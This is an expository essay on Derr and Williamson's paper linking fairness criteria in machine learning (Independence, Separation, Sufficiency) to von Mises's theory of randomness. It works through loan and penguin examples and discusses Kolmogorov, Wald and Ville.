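# Derr and Williamson on fairness, randomness and statistical independence

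## The paper and the ideas it starts from

Fair machine learning is the study of how to keep automated predictions about people from treating some groups unjustly. Programs find patterns in past records and use them to predict, for example, whether a defendant will reoffend, whom a firm should hire, or who will repay a loan. To build fairness into such a program, researchers need a definition of fairness that a computer can check. Many common definitions are statements about statistical independence, which means that learning one thing does not change the probability or frequency of another. For instance, a lender's approvals are statistically independent of sex if the lender approves men and women at the same rate.

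In *Fairness and Randomness in Machine Learning* (2025), Rabanus Derr and Robert C. Williamson of the University of Tübingen in Germany ask what statistical independence means when someone claims it about real people, and which groups a prediction should be fair to. They argue that Richard von Mises's theory of probability, which starts from long sequences of observations, gives independence a concrete meaning. They also argue that, in this theory, being fair to a set of groups is the same condition as being random relative to those groups. They conclude that no choice of groups is right for every problem, just as no single notion of randomness is.

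Williamson came to the question from the theory of machine learning. According to Cyber Valley's *Robert Williamson moves to Tübingen*, he had spent most of his career in Canberra before taking up a new chair for "Foundations of Machine Learning Systems" in April 2021. His FMLS group studies machine learning as one part of larger systems that include people. Derr worked on the paper with support from the International Max Planck Research School for Intelligent Systems.

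Derr and Williamson posted a first preprint on 27 July 2022, presented the work that October at the Philosophy of Science meets Machine Learning conference in Tübingen, and posted a revision on 16 November. *The New England Journal of Statistics in Data Science* published the final version online on 19 November 2024 and included it in its third volume, dated 2025. Derr and Williamson reworded the main claim between the preprint and the journal version. They knew of no earlier work that applied von Mises's idea of randomness to machine learning.

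### Three criteria and one set of loans

The fairness criteria use three letters. Ŷ is the prediction, or the decision that follows from it, which here is to approve or refuse a loan. Y is the true label the lender is trying to predict, which here is whether the applicant would repay. S is membership in a sensitive group, a set of people, such as one sex, to whom predictions must be fair. The sign ⊥ means "is statistically independent of", and a vertical bar means "among people who share the same value of".

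- Independence, Ŷ ⊥ S: the lender approves the same share of every group.
- Separation, Ŷ ⊥ S | Y: among people who would repay, the lender approves the same share of every group, and likewise among people who would not.
- Sufficiency, Y ⊥ S | Ŷ: among approved applicants the same share of every group would repay, and likewise among refused applicants.

"Independence" is capitalized when it means the fairness criterion, because all three fairness criteria are cases of statistical independence. *An Epistemic Approach to the Formal Specification of Statistical Machine Learning* (2020) also illustrates Independence with a bank whose lending rate must not be correlated with gender, and gives a relaxed version that allows a gap up to a stated size ε.

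Suppose a lender has 100 applicants from each of two groups and that, unrealistically, everyone's true label is known. (A real lender never learns whether the people it refused would have repaid.)

| | First group | Second group |
|---|---|---|
| Approved, would repay | 40 | 16 |
| Approved, would not repay | 10 | 16 |
| Refused, would repay | 10 | 4 |
| Refused, would not repay | 40 | 64 |

In the first group, 50 people would repay, and the lender approves 40 of them, or 80%. In the second group, 20 would repay, and the lender approves 16, also 80%. Among those who would not repay, the lender approves 10 of 50 in the first group and 16 of 80 in the second, or 20% of each, so Separation holds exactly.

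Independence fails because the lender approves 50% of the first group and 32% of the second. Sufficiency fails too. Of the approved applicants, 80% in the first group would repay, against 50% in the second. Of the refused applicants, 20% in the first group would repay, against about 6% in the second. A member of the second group could accurately complain of a lower approval rate, and the lender could accurately answer that it treats good risks alike and bad risks alike, whichever group they belong to.

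More careful lending would not make the conflict go away. Del Barrio, Gordaliza and Loubes (2020), in *Review of Mathematical frameworks for Fairness in Machine Learning*, write a group's approval rate as a sum of two parts:

P(Ŷ = 1 | S = s) = P(Y = 1 | S = s) × TPR + P(Y = 0 | S = s) × FPR

The true positive rate (TPR) is the share approved among those who would repay, and the false positive rate (FPR) is the share approved among those who would not. Separation requires both rates to be the same across groups. With a TPR of 0.8 and an FPR of 0.2, the lender approves 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.50 of the first group, where half would repay, and 0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.32 of the second, where a fifth would. The gap in approval rates is (0.5 − 0.2) × (0.8 − 0.2) = 0.18, the difference in repayment rates times the difference between TPR and FPR. It is zero only if the groups repay at equal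 rates or if the lender's predictions are worthless because it approves good and bad risks equally often.

Independence and Sufficiency also conflict. As del Barrio and colleagues note, the joint distribution of Y and Ŷ within a group depends only on how often the lender approves and how often people repay given the lender's decision. If neither differs between groups, the overall repayment rate cannot differ either, but here it does (50% against 20%). Separation and Sufficiency can both hold with unequal repayment rates only in special cases, such as when the lender predicts perfectly. Raising the second group's approvals to 50 to satisfy Independence would mean approving at least 30 people who would not repay.

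Derr and Williamson do not argue that any one of the three fairness criteria is best. They say that statistical independence is not the same as fairness, that the right definition depends on the context, and that their argument covers only these three criteria. They chose the three because most practical tools use them, presumably because such simple definitions are easy to build into a learning procedure. All three also depend on the choice of groups, so redrawing the groups in the table changes the percentages.

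They go further when they say that current fairness definitions "fail and even hurt in practice" because people wrongly assume a shared understanding of statistical independence. They support this with an imagined debate over a hiring algorithm for Kenya's public service, in which everyone relies on a private intuition of what independence means. That could happen, but they document no case of it. The loan example suggests a more ordinary source of trouble, since the lender and the applicant disagree about which rates should be equal even though they agree on every count and on what it means for two rates to be equal.

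### Kolmogorov's definition and the i.i.d. assumption

The table needed no theory of probability, only counting. A theory becomes necessary once the lender claims something about applicants who have not applied yet. Nearly everyone in machine learning then turns to the axioms that the Russian mathematician Andrei Kolmogorov published in 1933, in a short book usually known by the first word of its German title, the *Grundbegriffe*. In his theory an event is a set of possible outcomes, and a function P assigns each event a number between 0 and 1. Two events A and B are independent in Kolmogorov's sense if

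P(A ∩ B) = P(A)P(B),

where A ∩ B is the event that both happen. When P(B) is above zero, the equation amounts to saying that the probability of A given B equals the probability of A. Drawing one of the 200 applicants at random shows the test at work. The probability of drawing an approved applicant is 82/200, or 0.41, and the probability of drawing a member of the first group is 0.5, so independence would require 0.205 for both at once. The actual figure is 50/200, or 0.25.

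Textbooks usually assume that data points are independent and identically distributed (i.i.d.), which relies on the same definition. The points share one distribution, and knowing one gives no information about the others. If each applicant repays with probability 0.35, then under this assumption two given applicants both repay with probability 0.35 × 0.35, and each further applicant adds another factor of 0.35. A factory closure that put many borrowers out of work at once would violate independence, and a new branch in a richer town would bring in applicants with a different distribution.

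Statisticians accept the assumption because it lets them prove many useful guarantees. Vovk (2026), in *The non-mathematical section of Kolmogorov's Grundbegriffe*, restates a bound that follows from Kolmogorov's proof of the law of large numbers. In n independent trials, the probability that an event's observed frequency differs from its probability by more than ε is at most 1/(4nε²). With 10,000 applicants, the chance that the observed repayment rate is off by more than five percentage points is at most 1%. Much of the theory of why programs trained on old data should work on new data relies on guarantees of this kind.

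Derr and Williamson observe that textbooks speak of data "drawn independently" but never explain constructively what this drawing consists of. They also point out that fair machine learning uses independence twice, as an assumption about the data and as a requirement on the predictions. Del Barrio and colleagues, for example, open their review by assuming that the observations are i.i.d., and a few pages later define fairness as independence from the sensitive attribute. Researchers had treated these two uses as unrelated. Derr and Williamson suspected a connection, and they started from that suspicion when they identified fairness with randomness.

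### Two events on a die

Derr and Williamson object that Kolmogorov's definition of independence has no real-world meaning until somebody adds one. They illustrate this with a die. Let A be the event that the throw shows 1 or 2, and B the event that it shows 2 or 3. Both happen only when the die shows 2.

On a fair six-sided die, A and B each have probability 1/3. Both happen only when a 2 comes up, which has probability 1/6. This is more than the product of their probabilities, 1/9, so the events are dependent, and learning that B happened raises the probability of A from 1/3 to 1/2. On a fair four-sided die, the same events each have probability 1/2, and a 2 comes up with probability 1/4. This equals the product, so the events are independent. Whether two events are independent therefore depends on the probabilities as well as the events.

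Derr and Williamson instead compare the fair six-sided die with a loaded one that shows 2 or 3 with probability 1/2 each. Then P(A) = 1/2, P(B) = 1 and P(A ∩ B) = 1/2. Kolmogorov's equation holds, but only because B is certain, and a certain event is independent of every event. The four-sided die illustrates the point without this flaw, as would a six-sided die loaded so that 5 and 6 never come up and the other faces are equally likely.

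It also better supports another of their complaints. They quote Abraham De Moivre, who wrote in the eighteenth century that two events are independent when they have no connection and the happening of one "neither forwards nor obstructs" the happening of the other. Derr and Williamson take this to describe processes in the world, such as two separate throws, and von Mises likewise refused to speak of independence between single events. A single throw of the four-sided die settles both A and B. It is hard to think of a closer connection between two events, yet they satisfy Kolmogorov's equation because the probability of both happens to equal the product of their separate probabilities.

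This proves that Kolmogorov's equation is not a definition of causal separateness, but it does not show that the equation has no content. Over many throws of the four-sided die, about half of all throws land in A, and about half of the throws that land in B also land in A, so someone betting on A gains nothing from learning that B has happened. That is a fact about the world once P stands for a frequency. The complaint about independence is therefore a complaint about P, and Derr and Williamson more or less say so when they write that the interpretation of independence depends on the interpretation of probability.

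### What Kolmogorov left to the user

Kolmogorov deliberately left interpretation out of his axioms so that the same mathematics could be used with any interpretation. But he did address the matter in the *Grundbegriffe*. Vovk describes a two-page section there on how the theory relates to experience, with a title Kolmogorov adapted from von Mises. The section is about conditions that can be repeated without limit, and it connects probability to them through two principles. Under Principle A, one can be practically certain that the frequency of an event over many repetitions will differ only slightly from its probability. Under Principle B, one can be practically certain that an event of very small probability will not happen on a single occasion.

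Principle A is enough to interpret the fairness criteria. If approval and group membership are independent in Kolmogorov's sense, then over many applicants the approval rate in the group will be close to the overall rate, unless the group is vanishingly small. Kolmogorov used Principle A to motivate his first five axioms, which concern finitely many events. He thought an empirical meaning was almost impossible to explain only for the sixth, which concerns infinite sequences of events. He later returned to the subject with a frequentist theory of probability in 1963 and then an algorithmic theory of randomness (Vovk and Shafer, 2003, *Kolmogorov's Contributions to the Foundations of Probability*). So "detached from meaning" is a fair description of his axioms, but less so of Kolmogorov himself. Derr and Williamson know part of this history, since they cite a footnote in which Kolmogorov refers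 the reader to von Mises.

Whitmeyer (2024), in *Calibrating the Subjective*, recalls an alternative to reading probabilities as frequencies. In the tradition of the Italian statistician Bruno de Finetti, a probability is the rate at which a person is willing to bet on an event. Independence then means that learning an applicant's group would not change the odds at which the lender would bet on approval, or on repayment. Derr and Williamson concede that degrees of belief can supply a meaning. They object that their own sketch of such an account gives no reason why beliefs should obey Kolmogorov's rules, and that it does not refer to an objective world.

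*A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions* (2026) offers one answer to the first objection, based on calibration, the requirement that predictions match observed frequencies. If a forecaster's predictions of rain are calibrated, their predictions of no rain will be calibrated only if each is one minus the number given for rain, as the probability rules prescribe. A forecaster who uses any other number will make worse decisions for some possible stakes. The paper presents this as a reason to follow the rules, but one that other reasons could outweigh.

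The second objection matters more for fairness. If independence is a matter of belief, two auditors with different opinions can disagree about whether the same loan book is fair without either being mistaken. A rejected applicant would probably want the verdict to rest on something both auditors can count. This is a reason to prefer frequencies, and it holds even if Kolmogorov's definition is meaningful. It only requires anyone who writes Ŷ ⊥ S to say which interpretation of probability they mean. Von Mises defined probability in terms of frequencies, whereas users of Kolmogorov's theory add them afterwards.

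## Von Mises's account of randomness and the case against it

Richard von Mises published his theory of probability in 1919. According to Bienvenu, Shafer and Shen, in *On the history of martingales in the study of randomness*, he wanted probability theory to study random sequences in the way geometry studies lines and planes. Infinitely long lines and infinite sequences of coin tosses are both idealizations that make the mathematics simpler. He called these random sequences collectives, and in his theory a probability exists only within a collective. To ask how probable it is that a lender approves a loan, one must first specify the sequence of applicants.

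### Collectives and selection rules

The simplest collective is a sequence x of 0s and 1s. Suppose x(i) is 1 if the lender approves applicant i, and 0 if it refuses. The share of 1s among the first n applicants must approach a fixed number p as n grows, and p is then the probability of approval. This limiting frequency must also stay the same when someone looks at only part of the sequence.

A selection rule s determines which part to look at. It is another 0-1 sequence, with infinitely many 1s, and it picks out position i of x whenever s(i) = 1. The rule is admissible if, as n grows,

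(number of i ≤ n with s(i) = 1 and x(i) = 1) / (number of i ≤ n with s(i) = 1) → p.

In other words, the selected applicants have the same long-run approval rate as all applicants. If the frequencies of x converge and every rule in a stated set is admissible, x is a collective with respect to that set, or random relative to it.

In the sequence 1, 0, 1, 0, ..., the frequency of 1s is 1/2. A rule that selects the odd positions gives 1, 1, 1, ..., with frequency 1, so that rule is not admissible. A rule that selects the first two of every four positions gives 1, 0, 1, 0, ... again, with frequency 1/2. The sequence is therefore random relative to the second rule but not the first.

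Von Mises thought of selection rules as gambling systems. Someone who bets on 1 at the odd positions wins every time, while someone who bets on the first two of every four only breaks even. He took it as a fact of experience that no such system works in a real game of chance, and compared this to the impossibility of a perpetual motion machine. *Roots of Randomness*, a study of his definition, gives the example of betting only on tosses whose number is prime, a system whose only advantage, according to the mathematician Joseph Doob, is the growing free time between bets.

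### Why the set of rules cannot include everything

The German mathematician Erich Kamke objected that almost no sequence would be random if the definition left out the stated set and admitted every possible selection rule. Any sequence with infinitely many 1s can serve as its own selection rule. It selects exactly the positions that hold a 1, so the result is 1, 1, 1, ..., whatever the original frequency was. If the sequence has infinitely many 0s, another rule selects only those. Only sequences that eventually repeat one value forever are random relative to all rules.

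Von Mises replied that a rule must not use the outcome it is deciding about, and that Kamke's rule uses only that outcome. *Roots of Randomness* agrees with him, and adds that whether a rule is admissible depends on how the rule and the sequence were produced. This is a good answer for a casino, where the gambler has to bet before the toss, but it is less useful to Derr and Williamson, who treat a rule as a 0-1 sequence, regardless of how it was produced. They accept Kamke's conclusion and limit the set of rules. *Introduction to foundations of probability and randomness (for students in physics)* (2014) also credits Kamke's argument with showing mathematicians that they had to restrict the rules.

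In the 1930s Abraham Wald proved that restricted sets work. If the rules can be numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on, then collectives exist for every probability strictly between 0 and 1. His method is easy to follow for a short list of rules. Sort the positions by which rules select them, and write 1, 0, 1, 0, ... separately into each class of positions. If the only rule is the one for odd positions, the odd positions and the even positions each receive 1, 0, 1, 0, ..., which makes the whole sequence

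1, 1, 0, 0, 1, 1, 0, 0, ...

The rule for odd positions is now admissible. But the rule that selects the first two of every four positions, which was harmless before, now selects only 1s. One could add this rule to the list and build a new sequence, but some other rule would be inadmissible for that sequence.

Wald's result satisfied von Mises, who had come to hold that any given problem involves only a few selection rules, and that randomness means assuming that those few leave the frequencies unchanged. Derr and Williamson follow him and insist on choosing the rules before looking at the data. Otherwise anyone could take a finished sequence and find some rules that leave its frequencies unchanged.

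Derr and Williamson also make one simplification, mentioned in a footnote. Von Mises let a rule use all earlier outcomes to decide whether to select the next one, as when a gambler bets only after nine heads in a row. They require a rule to fix all the positions it selects before anyone sees an outcome. This suits sensitive groups, because an applicant's sex does not depend on how the lender treated earlier applicants.

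But the simplification makes randomness much weaker. Suppose someone tosses a fair coin and writes every result down twice. With probability one, a rule fixed without knowledge of the tosses will still select heads half the time. But a gambler who can see past results can bet at every even position that the last result will repeat, and will never lose. As *Roots of Randomness* shows, von Mises's own theory implies that two successive tosses of a fair coin both land heads a quarter of the time. The proof uses a rule that looks back, selecting the even-numbered tosses that follow a head. In the doubled sequence, an odd-numbered result and the one after it are both heads half the time. So a sequence can be random in Derr and Williamson's sense, relative to a long list of groups, and still be very easy to predict.

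### Independence between collectives

Von Mises defined statistical independence in nearly the same way as admissibility, with a second collective y in place of the selection rule. A collective x is independent of y if 1s are as frequent in x at the positions where y has a 1 as they are overall. Suppose the 200 loan applicants from the earlier table came back in the same order forever, and let x mark approvals and y mark members of the first group. The lender approves 41% of all applicants but 50% of the first group, so approval and membership are not independent. Unlike a selection rule, y must have a limiting frequency of its own, and it does not need to contain infinitely many 1s.

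Derr and Williamson prove two theorems that connect this definition to Kolmogorov's product rule. Let A be the set of positions where x has a 1, let B be the set of positions that a rule selects, and let ν stand for the long-run share of all positions that lie in a set. Among the first n positions, it is always true that

(share in both A and B) = (share of B that is also in A) × (share in B).

If the rule is admissible, the first factor on the right approaches ν(A). If B has a limiting frequency, the second factor approaches ν(B). This gives Theorem 1, ν(A ∩ B) = ν(A)ν(B), which is Kolmogorov's equation with frequencies in place of probabilities. Theorem 2 is the converse. Its proof divides that equation by ν(B) to show that the rule is admissible, so ν(B) must be above zero.

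That condition matters for very rare groups. If every entry at a perfect square position (1, 4, 9, 16, ...) in the sequence 1, 0, 1, 0, ... is changed to 0, the overall frequency of 1s stays at 1/2 because squares become so rare. The product rule still holds, since both sides are zero, but a lender who followed this sequence would refuse every applicant at a square position. The sequence fails von Mises's definition because the frequency of 1s at those positions is 0 instead of 1/2.

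Theorem 1 also applies only to selection rules that have a frequency, and some don't. For example, suppose a rule divides the positions into blocks of length 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, and selects every other block. The share of positions selected so far keeps oscillating between about one third and two thirds. Such a selection rule can still be admissible, but the product rule can't be applied to it because ν(B) doesn't exist.

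Long-run frequencies also violate Kolmogorov's sixth axiom, which would require infinitely many frequencies to add up correctly. Any single position has frequency zero, but all the positions together have frequency one. Derr and Williamson therefore prove their theorems in a weaker theory that requires only finite sums to work and includes both von Mises's and Kolmogorov's theories as special cases. The two definitions of independence agree for a group that makes up a stable share of the population.

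### Flu in a penguin colony

Derr and Williamson use a colony of penguins to contrast von Mises's randomness with the i.i.d. assumption. Each penguin has a sex and either has the flu or does not. They call von Mises's randomness horizontal. It is a relation between two sequences that run through the whole colony, one for sex and one for flu. Flu is random relative to sex if the flu rate among the selected sex equals the rate in the colony. In what they call vertical randomness, which is a relation between penguins, each penguin has its own random variable for flu, and these variables are i.i.d.

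Data can be i.i.d. without being random relative to an attribute such as sex, and vice versa. Suppose that half the penguins are female, and that 30% of females and 10% of males have the flu. A biologist who draws penguins independently gets i.i.d. data, but the flu rate is 30% among females and 20% overall, so flu is not random relative to sex. Now suppose instead that the flu spreads from neighbor to neighbor but affects both sexes equally. Then flu is random relative to sex, but the data are not independent, because one sick penguin makes it more likely that the next is sick.

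Derr and Williamson call the i.i.d. assumption "absolute and universal", in contrast to a randomness that is relative to a choice of rules. This overstates the difference. In Kolmogorov's framework, one can describe penguin i by a pair of random variables, Fᵢ for flu and Sᵢ for sex, and assume that the pairs are i.i.d. across penguins. That assumption leaves open whether Fᵢ and Sᵢ are independent of each other, which can be stated using Kolmogorov's definition. If they are, the law of large numbers implies horizontal randomness, since the flu rate among females approaches the overall rate with probability one. *Roots of Randomness* gives a more general theorem, by which an i.i.d. sequence of 0s and 1s passes any countable set of rules with probability one, including rules that depend on earlier terms.

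The i.i.d. assumption also depends on what one knows. In the colony where females are sicker, a biologist who has learned every penguin's sex can no longer treat their flu values as identically distributed. The remaining difference is that von Mises's definition requires people to name the groups they have in mind, whereas someone can assume i.i.d. data without mentioning sex.

### Infinite sequences and finite populations

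All of this relies on infinite sequences, but no lender has infinitely many applicants. A finite record does not determine a limit. If a lender has approved half of its first million applicants, the limiting frequency could still be any number from 0 to 1, or might not exist. Derr and Williamson admit this in an appendix. They assume that the frequencies in a long enough record are close to the limit, an assumption they call "crucial and debatable".

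Derr and Williamson have also written with Christian Fröhlich about sequences whose relative frequencies never converge, in *Towards a strictly frequentist theory of imprecise probability* (2023). Imprecise probability allows a range of values where the usual theory requires a single number. For example, if a sequence has 1s in every other block of length 1, 2, 4, 8, ... and 0s in the rest, the probability of a 1 would range from one third to two thirds.

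The limiting frequency of an infinite sequence also depends on its order. The sequence 1, 0, 1, 0, ... contains infinitely many 1s and 0s, so one can rearrange its entries as 1, 1, 0, 1, 1, 0, ... without running out of 1s, and the limiting frequency of 1s rises from 1/2 to 2/3. Coin tosses have a natural order, and perhaps loan applications do too, but penguins do not. One could make the approval rates of two infinite groups equal or unequal by choosing the order in which people are listed. In a finite population, the order makes no difference. Derr and Williamson note that the limit needs an order and that one can generalize sequences to other ordered structures, but someone would still have to choose the structure.

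The philosopher Alan Hájek rejects hypothetical frequentism, the view that a probability is the frequency an event would have if the trials went on forever. In a passage quoted in Vervoort's *A unified interpretation of probability* (2026), Hájek objects that frequentists who appeal to such trials are no longer empiricists, since they are talking about something that does not happen and might even break the laws of nature. Vervoort answers that the frequentist claim can be read as a factual one, that longer runs of trials give steadier frequencies, and that countless experiments confirm it. Physicists also rely on hypothetical cases without anyone objecting, as when they define an electric field by the force that would act on a small charge placed there.

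Derr and Williamson cite Hájek's fifteen arguments against the view but do not answer them one by one. They reply that von Mises's idealization is at least explicit, whereas Kolmogorov's axioms do not state how they idealize the world. Being explicit helps an auditor who wants to know what to check, but it does not help with the order of the penguins. Kolmogorov's *Grundbegriffe* also does connect probability to frequency, through Principle A, without using an infinite sequence.

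### Ville's winning gambler

In 1939 the French mathematician Jean Ville published a different objection, one that applies even if infinite sequences are allowed. He proved that for any countable set of selection rules there is a sequence with frequency 1/2 that passes every rule, but in which the 1s never outnumber the 0s. Lieb, Osherson and Weinstein (2018), in *Elementary Proof of a Theorem of Jean Ville*, give a short proof. Wald's method produces the mirror image, since in 1, 1, 0, 0, 1, 1, 0, 0, ... the 0s never outnumber the 1s. With a fair coin, by contrast, heads and tails overtake each other infinitely often with probability one.

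A gambler can make money from Ville's sequence. If the lead of the 0s grows without limit, the gambler can bet one euro on 0 at every toss, never fall below the starting sum, and eventually win any amount. If the lead instead keeps returning to a maximum, the gambler can bet on 1 each time it gets there, because the next toss must be a 1. *Monotonous betting strategies in warped casinos* (2018) shows that a mixture of two strategies, one that bets only on 0 and one that bets only on 1, wins against the sequence.

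Selection rules miss this because they detect only changes in frequency. If the 0s lead by 1,000 after a million tosses, the gambler is 1,000 euros ahead, but the share of 0s is 50.05%. The lead can keep growing while the share falls back toward a half. Betting strategies are therefore the stricter test. As *Algorithmic information theory and martingales* (2009) explains, for any selection rule there is also a betting strategy that wins against every sequence the rule exposes.

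Shafer and Vovk (2003), in *The origins and legacy of Kolmogorov's Grundbegriffe*, conclude that Ville refuted the claim that collectives provide a foundation for probability. Neither Wald nor von Mises accepted that the claim had been refuted. Ville's teacher Maurice Fréchet presented the objection at a conference in Geneva in 1937, where Wald complained that critics who had blamed collectives for excluding too many sequences now blamed them for excluding too few. According to Bienvenu and colleagues, he also questioned whether every long-run property is as important as the convergence of frequencies. Von Mises accepted Ville's theorem but saw no reason to change his theory.

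For fairness, Wald's reply seems mostly right. The usual criteria compare rates between groups and do not require approvals to look like coin tosses. But Ville's sequence also shows that the limit of a rate guarantees little about the rate at any particular time. A lender could approve half of all applicants but follow Ville's sequence for the members of one group. On any date, no more than half of that group's applicants so far would have been approved, and the rate could be below half every time anyone checked. Von Mises's definition would still count the approvals as independent of the group, because the group's rate approaches a half.

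### Two accounts without infinite sequences

Two philosophical papers from September 2026 try to keep the link between probability and frequency without von Mises's infinite sequences. In *A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions*, Benedikt Höltgen argues that every probability is the output of a prediction method, which reduces a situation to a few features and turns them into a number. When doctors told Angelina Jolie that she had an 87% risk of breast cancer, they presumably considered only that she was a woman with a certain genetic mutation and looked up the rate among such women. On this view, even the probabilities of a fair die depend on a model, since they are based on nothing about the throw except the die's symmetry.

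Höltgen judges predictions by calibration on a finite set, where the predicted probabilities must add up to the number of events that happen. In the loan example, 70 of the 200 applicants would repay. A lender that predicts 0.35 for each of them is calibrated on the whole set, since 200 × 0.35 = 70. This criterion needs no limit and does not depend on the order of the applicants. It also lets the lender correctly predict its total profit from lending to all of them, if it earns the same from every repaid loan and loses the same on every default.

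But the same predictions are badly wrong within each group. They imply 35 repayments in each, when 50 people in the first group and 20 in the second would repay. So Höltgen's account also requires a choice of sets. Höltgen asks for calibration on sets of cases where the same amount is at stake, which is a sensible choice for someone who wants to maximize profit but not an obvious one for someone who cares about fairness.

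Vervoort stays closer to von Mises and keeps the idea that frequencies become stable when people repeat an experiment under the same conditions. Vervoort replaces the infinite limit with a stated precision δ. After enough trials, the observed frequency stays within δ of the probability. For n trials, δ is typically about 1/√n, which is one percentage point when n is 10,000. The conditions must cover the object, whatever sets it in motion and whatever records the result. For a die, these are the die, the throwing hand and the table.

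Vervoort drops selection rules as superfluous. The main argument is a proof, credited to the philosopher Gillies, that stable frequencies are enough to derive Kolmogorov's axioms. Stable frequencies may be all a physicist needs, but Derr and Williamson use the selection rules. Stability alone doesn't rule out unequal approval rates, since a lender can approve 50% of one group and 32% of another year after year.

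## Why fairness to groups becomes a form of randomness

A list of who belongs to a sensitive group can serve as a selection rule. Derr and Williamson write a 1 at the position of every member and a 0 at the position of everyone else, which gives a membership sequence sⱼ for each group j. Their Definition 4 calls a sequence x fair to a set of groups if

x ⊥ sⱼ for every group j in the set,

where ⊥ means independence in von Mises's sense. In a fair sequence, 1s are as frequent among the members of each group as they are among everyone.

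### One definition for three criteria

The definition covers all three fairness criteria because x can list different things:

- For Independence, x lists the predictions for everyone.
- For Separation, x lists the predictions for people who share a true label.
- For Sufficiency, x lists the true labels of people who received the same prediction.

The loan example, which fails Independence, also shows how Separation and Sufficiency work. The test for Separation uses only the 70 applicants who would repay, with the membership sequence shortened to match. The lender approves 56 of these 70, and 40 of the 50 who belong to the first group, so both approval rates are 80%. The test for Sufficiency uses only the 82 approved applicants. Of these, 56 would repay, or 68%, but 40 of the 50 approved applicants in the first group would, or 80%.

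Separation also needs a second test, on the applicants who would not repay, and Sufficiency needs one on the refused applicants. Derr and Williamson leave out these second tests in a simulation they added to the journal version. Each simulated person has a number x, drawn from a normal distribution with mean −1 and standard deviation 1 if the person's true label is 0, or mean 1 and standard deviation 0.5 if it is 1. A program converts x into a probability, e^(2x − 0.2) / (1 + e^(2x − 0.2)), and approves the person if the probability is above a chosen threshold. Group A is everyone whose number is between −2 and −1, and group B is everyone whose number is below −1.5 or above 1.5, so some people belong to both.

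Derr and Williamson plot how the rates change with the threshold. At a threshold of 0.5, the program approves everyone whose number is above 0.1. If the two labels are equally common, this gives the following approximate rates:

| | Everyone | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approved | 55% | 0% | 35% |
| Approved, among those with label 1 | 96% | 0% | 100% |
| Label 1, among those approved | 88% | nobody approved | 96% |
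| Approved, among those with label 0 | 14% | 0% | 2% |
| Label 1, among those refused | 4% | 0% | 0% |

The plots cover only the first three rows. Looking at positive cases alone can miss a violation of Separation. Suppose the lender in the loan example approved 40, instead of 16, of the 80 people in the second group who would not repay. It would still approve 80% of the people in each group who would repay, but it would approve 20% of those who would not repay in the first group and 50% in the second.

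The simulation shows that one can compute these rates from a finite sample. Derr and Williamson say that there is "nothing special" about their definitions, and that existing algorithms for fair prediction work with them unchanged.

### What the equivalence can establish

By Proposition 1, a sequence in which the frequency of 1s converges is fair to a set of groups if and only if it is random relative to that set. The proof takes one line, because both definitions require that selecting the members of any one group leave the frequency of 1s unchanged. The definitions differ slightly, and only for very small groups and groups without a stable share of the population.

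An equivalence of this kind cannot reveal anything new about lenders or borrowers. It works more like a translation, which lets people apply theorems about collectives to fair predictions. Wald's theorem, for example, implies that for any numbered list of groups and any approval rate strictly between 0 and 1, some sequence of approvals is fair to every group on the list. (Whether those approvals would go to people who repay is another matter.)

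The proposition also does not show that fairness and randomness are the same in the ordinary sense of the words. Derr and Williamson concede that the equivalence holds only because of the "very reductionist perspective on fairness" in machine learning, and they take the equivalence as a sign of how deficient that perspective is.

Derr and Williamson also reduce randomness to independence. They list four intuitions about random sequences: such a sequence is typical, cannot be compressed, cannot be predicted, and is independent of certain other sequences. Proposition 1 uses only the last. As the doubled coin tosses showed, a sequence can have this independence and still be easy to predict.

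Derr and Williamson have become more careful about what they claim. In the abstract of the first preprint, they argued that randomness and fairness "can be considered equivalent concepts in machine learning". In their revision of November 2022, they called the same statement a hypothesis, although it follows from two definitions. In the journal abstract, they claim an equivalence between the dispute over which groups a prediction should be fair to and the dispute over which selection rules define randomness. They still use the word "hypothesis" in the introduction, and they still equate randomness with fairness in a heading.

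The journal abstract's version is the easiest to defend. But its claim that being fair is "precisely as hard" as defining randomness is doubtful, because people argue about the two choices for different reasons. A casino cares about a selection rule if a gambler could use it to win, whereas a lender's treatment of women matters because of how people have treated women in the past and what the law requires.

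### Whether randomness is an ethical choice

One of the four consequences Derr and Williamson draw from the proposition is that randomness is an ethical choice and fairness is a modeling assumption. On this view, whoever chooses the selection rules that define randomness also chooses which groups a random sequence is fair to.

Derr and Williamson illustrate this with a well-known definition of randomness by the Swedish mathematician Per Martin-Löf, which is often treated as universal. A sequence that is random in Martin-Löf's sense is independent of every selection rule that a computer program can carry out. It is therefore fair to every group that a program can pick out, and could discriminate only against other groups. They object that the moral significance of the groups a program can pick out is completely unclear, and that nobody has established whether these include groups defined by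 gender. They see this as a further reason to reject any universal definition of randomness.

This is a good reason not to let a mathematical definition choose the sensitive groups. It does not show that randomness is ethical in itself, because two statements can share a formula and differ morally. In the penguin colony, "flu is random relative to sex" describes the data, so if it is false, the biologist has made a mistake but nobody has wronged the female penguins. "Approval should be random relative to sex" is a demand, and a lender who ignores it does not make it false. An assumption about data becomes morally important through how people use it. For example, a health service that wrongly assumed a disease was equally common in both sexes might send too little vaccine to the sex that needed more.

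Hertweck, Heitz and Loi (2021), in *On the Moral Justification of Statistical Parity*, ask when the demand for Independence is morally justified. They complain that researchers often defend it by citing mathematical properties that happen to have names like "fairness" and "non-discrimination". To find a moral rule, they distinguish between the potential people are born with, the abilities they develop, and the measurements a decision-maker sees. Groups can come to differ as potential develops into abilities or as abilities are measured. Lenders may have let men pay late more often than they let women, so women's credit records understate how reliably they repay. Or women may really repay less often, because more of them are single parents.

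They use two invented cases to reject what they suggest is the natural rule, which is to enforce Independence if and only if the groups start with equal potential and either the measurements are biased or unjust conditions have made the groups' abilities unequal.

In the first example, discrimination has forced the mothers in one group to live near polluting factories, so more of their children are born with a severe disease. Treatment during pregnancy cures the disease but causes regular migraines, and a program predicts perfectly which children need it. The rule calls for Independence here, but equalizing the treatment rates would mean treating a healthy child or leaving a sick one untreated, and nobody would be better off.

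In the second case, drones rescue people from a flood. One group lives mostly in the crowded city and the other mostly in the suburbs, though not because of any injustice. If the drones go where they can save the most people, members of the city group are ten times as likely to be rescued. Saving the most people does not require Independence, but Hertweck and colleagues think that fairness does, at least as something to weigh against the number of lives saved. They admit that this case is less clear than the first.

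So enforcing the same equation can be wrong after an injustice but worthwhile without one, which means that the moral argument has to come from outside the formula. Hertweck and colleagues suggest looking at how a decision distributes benefits and harms, as well as at what caused the groups to differ. This fits the view that the right definition of fairness depends on the context, for which Derr and Williamson cite them.

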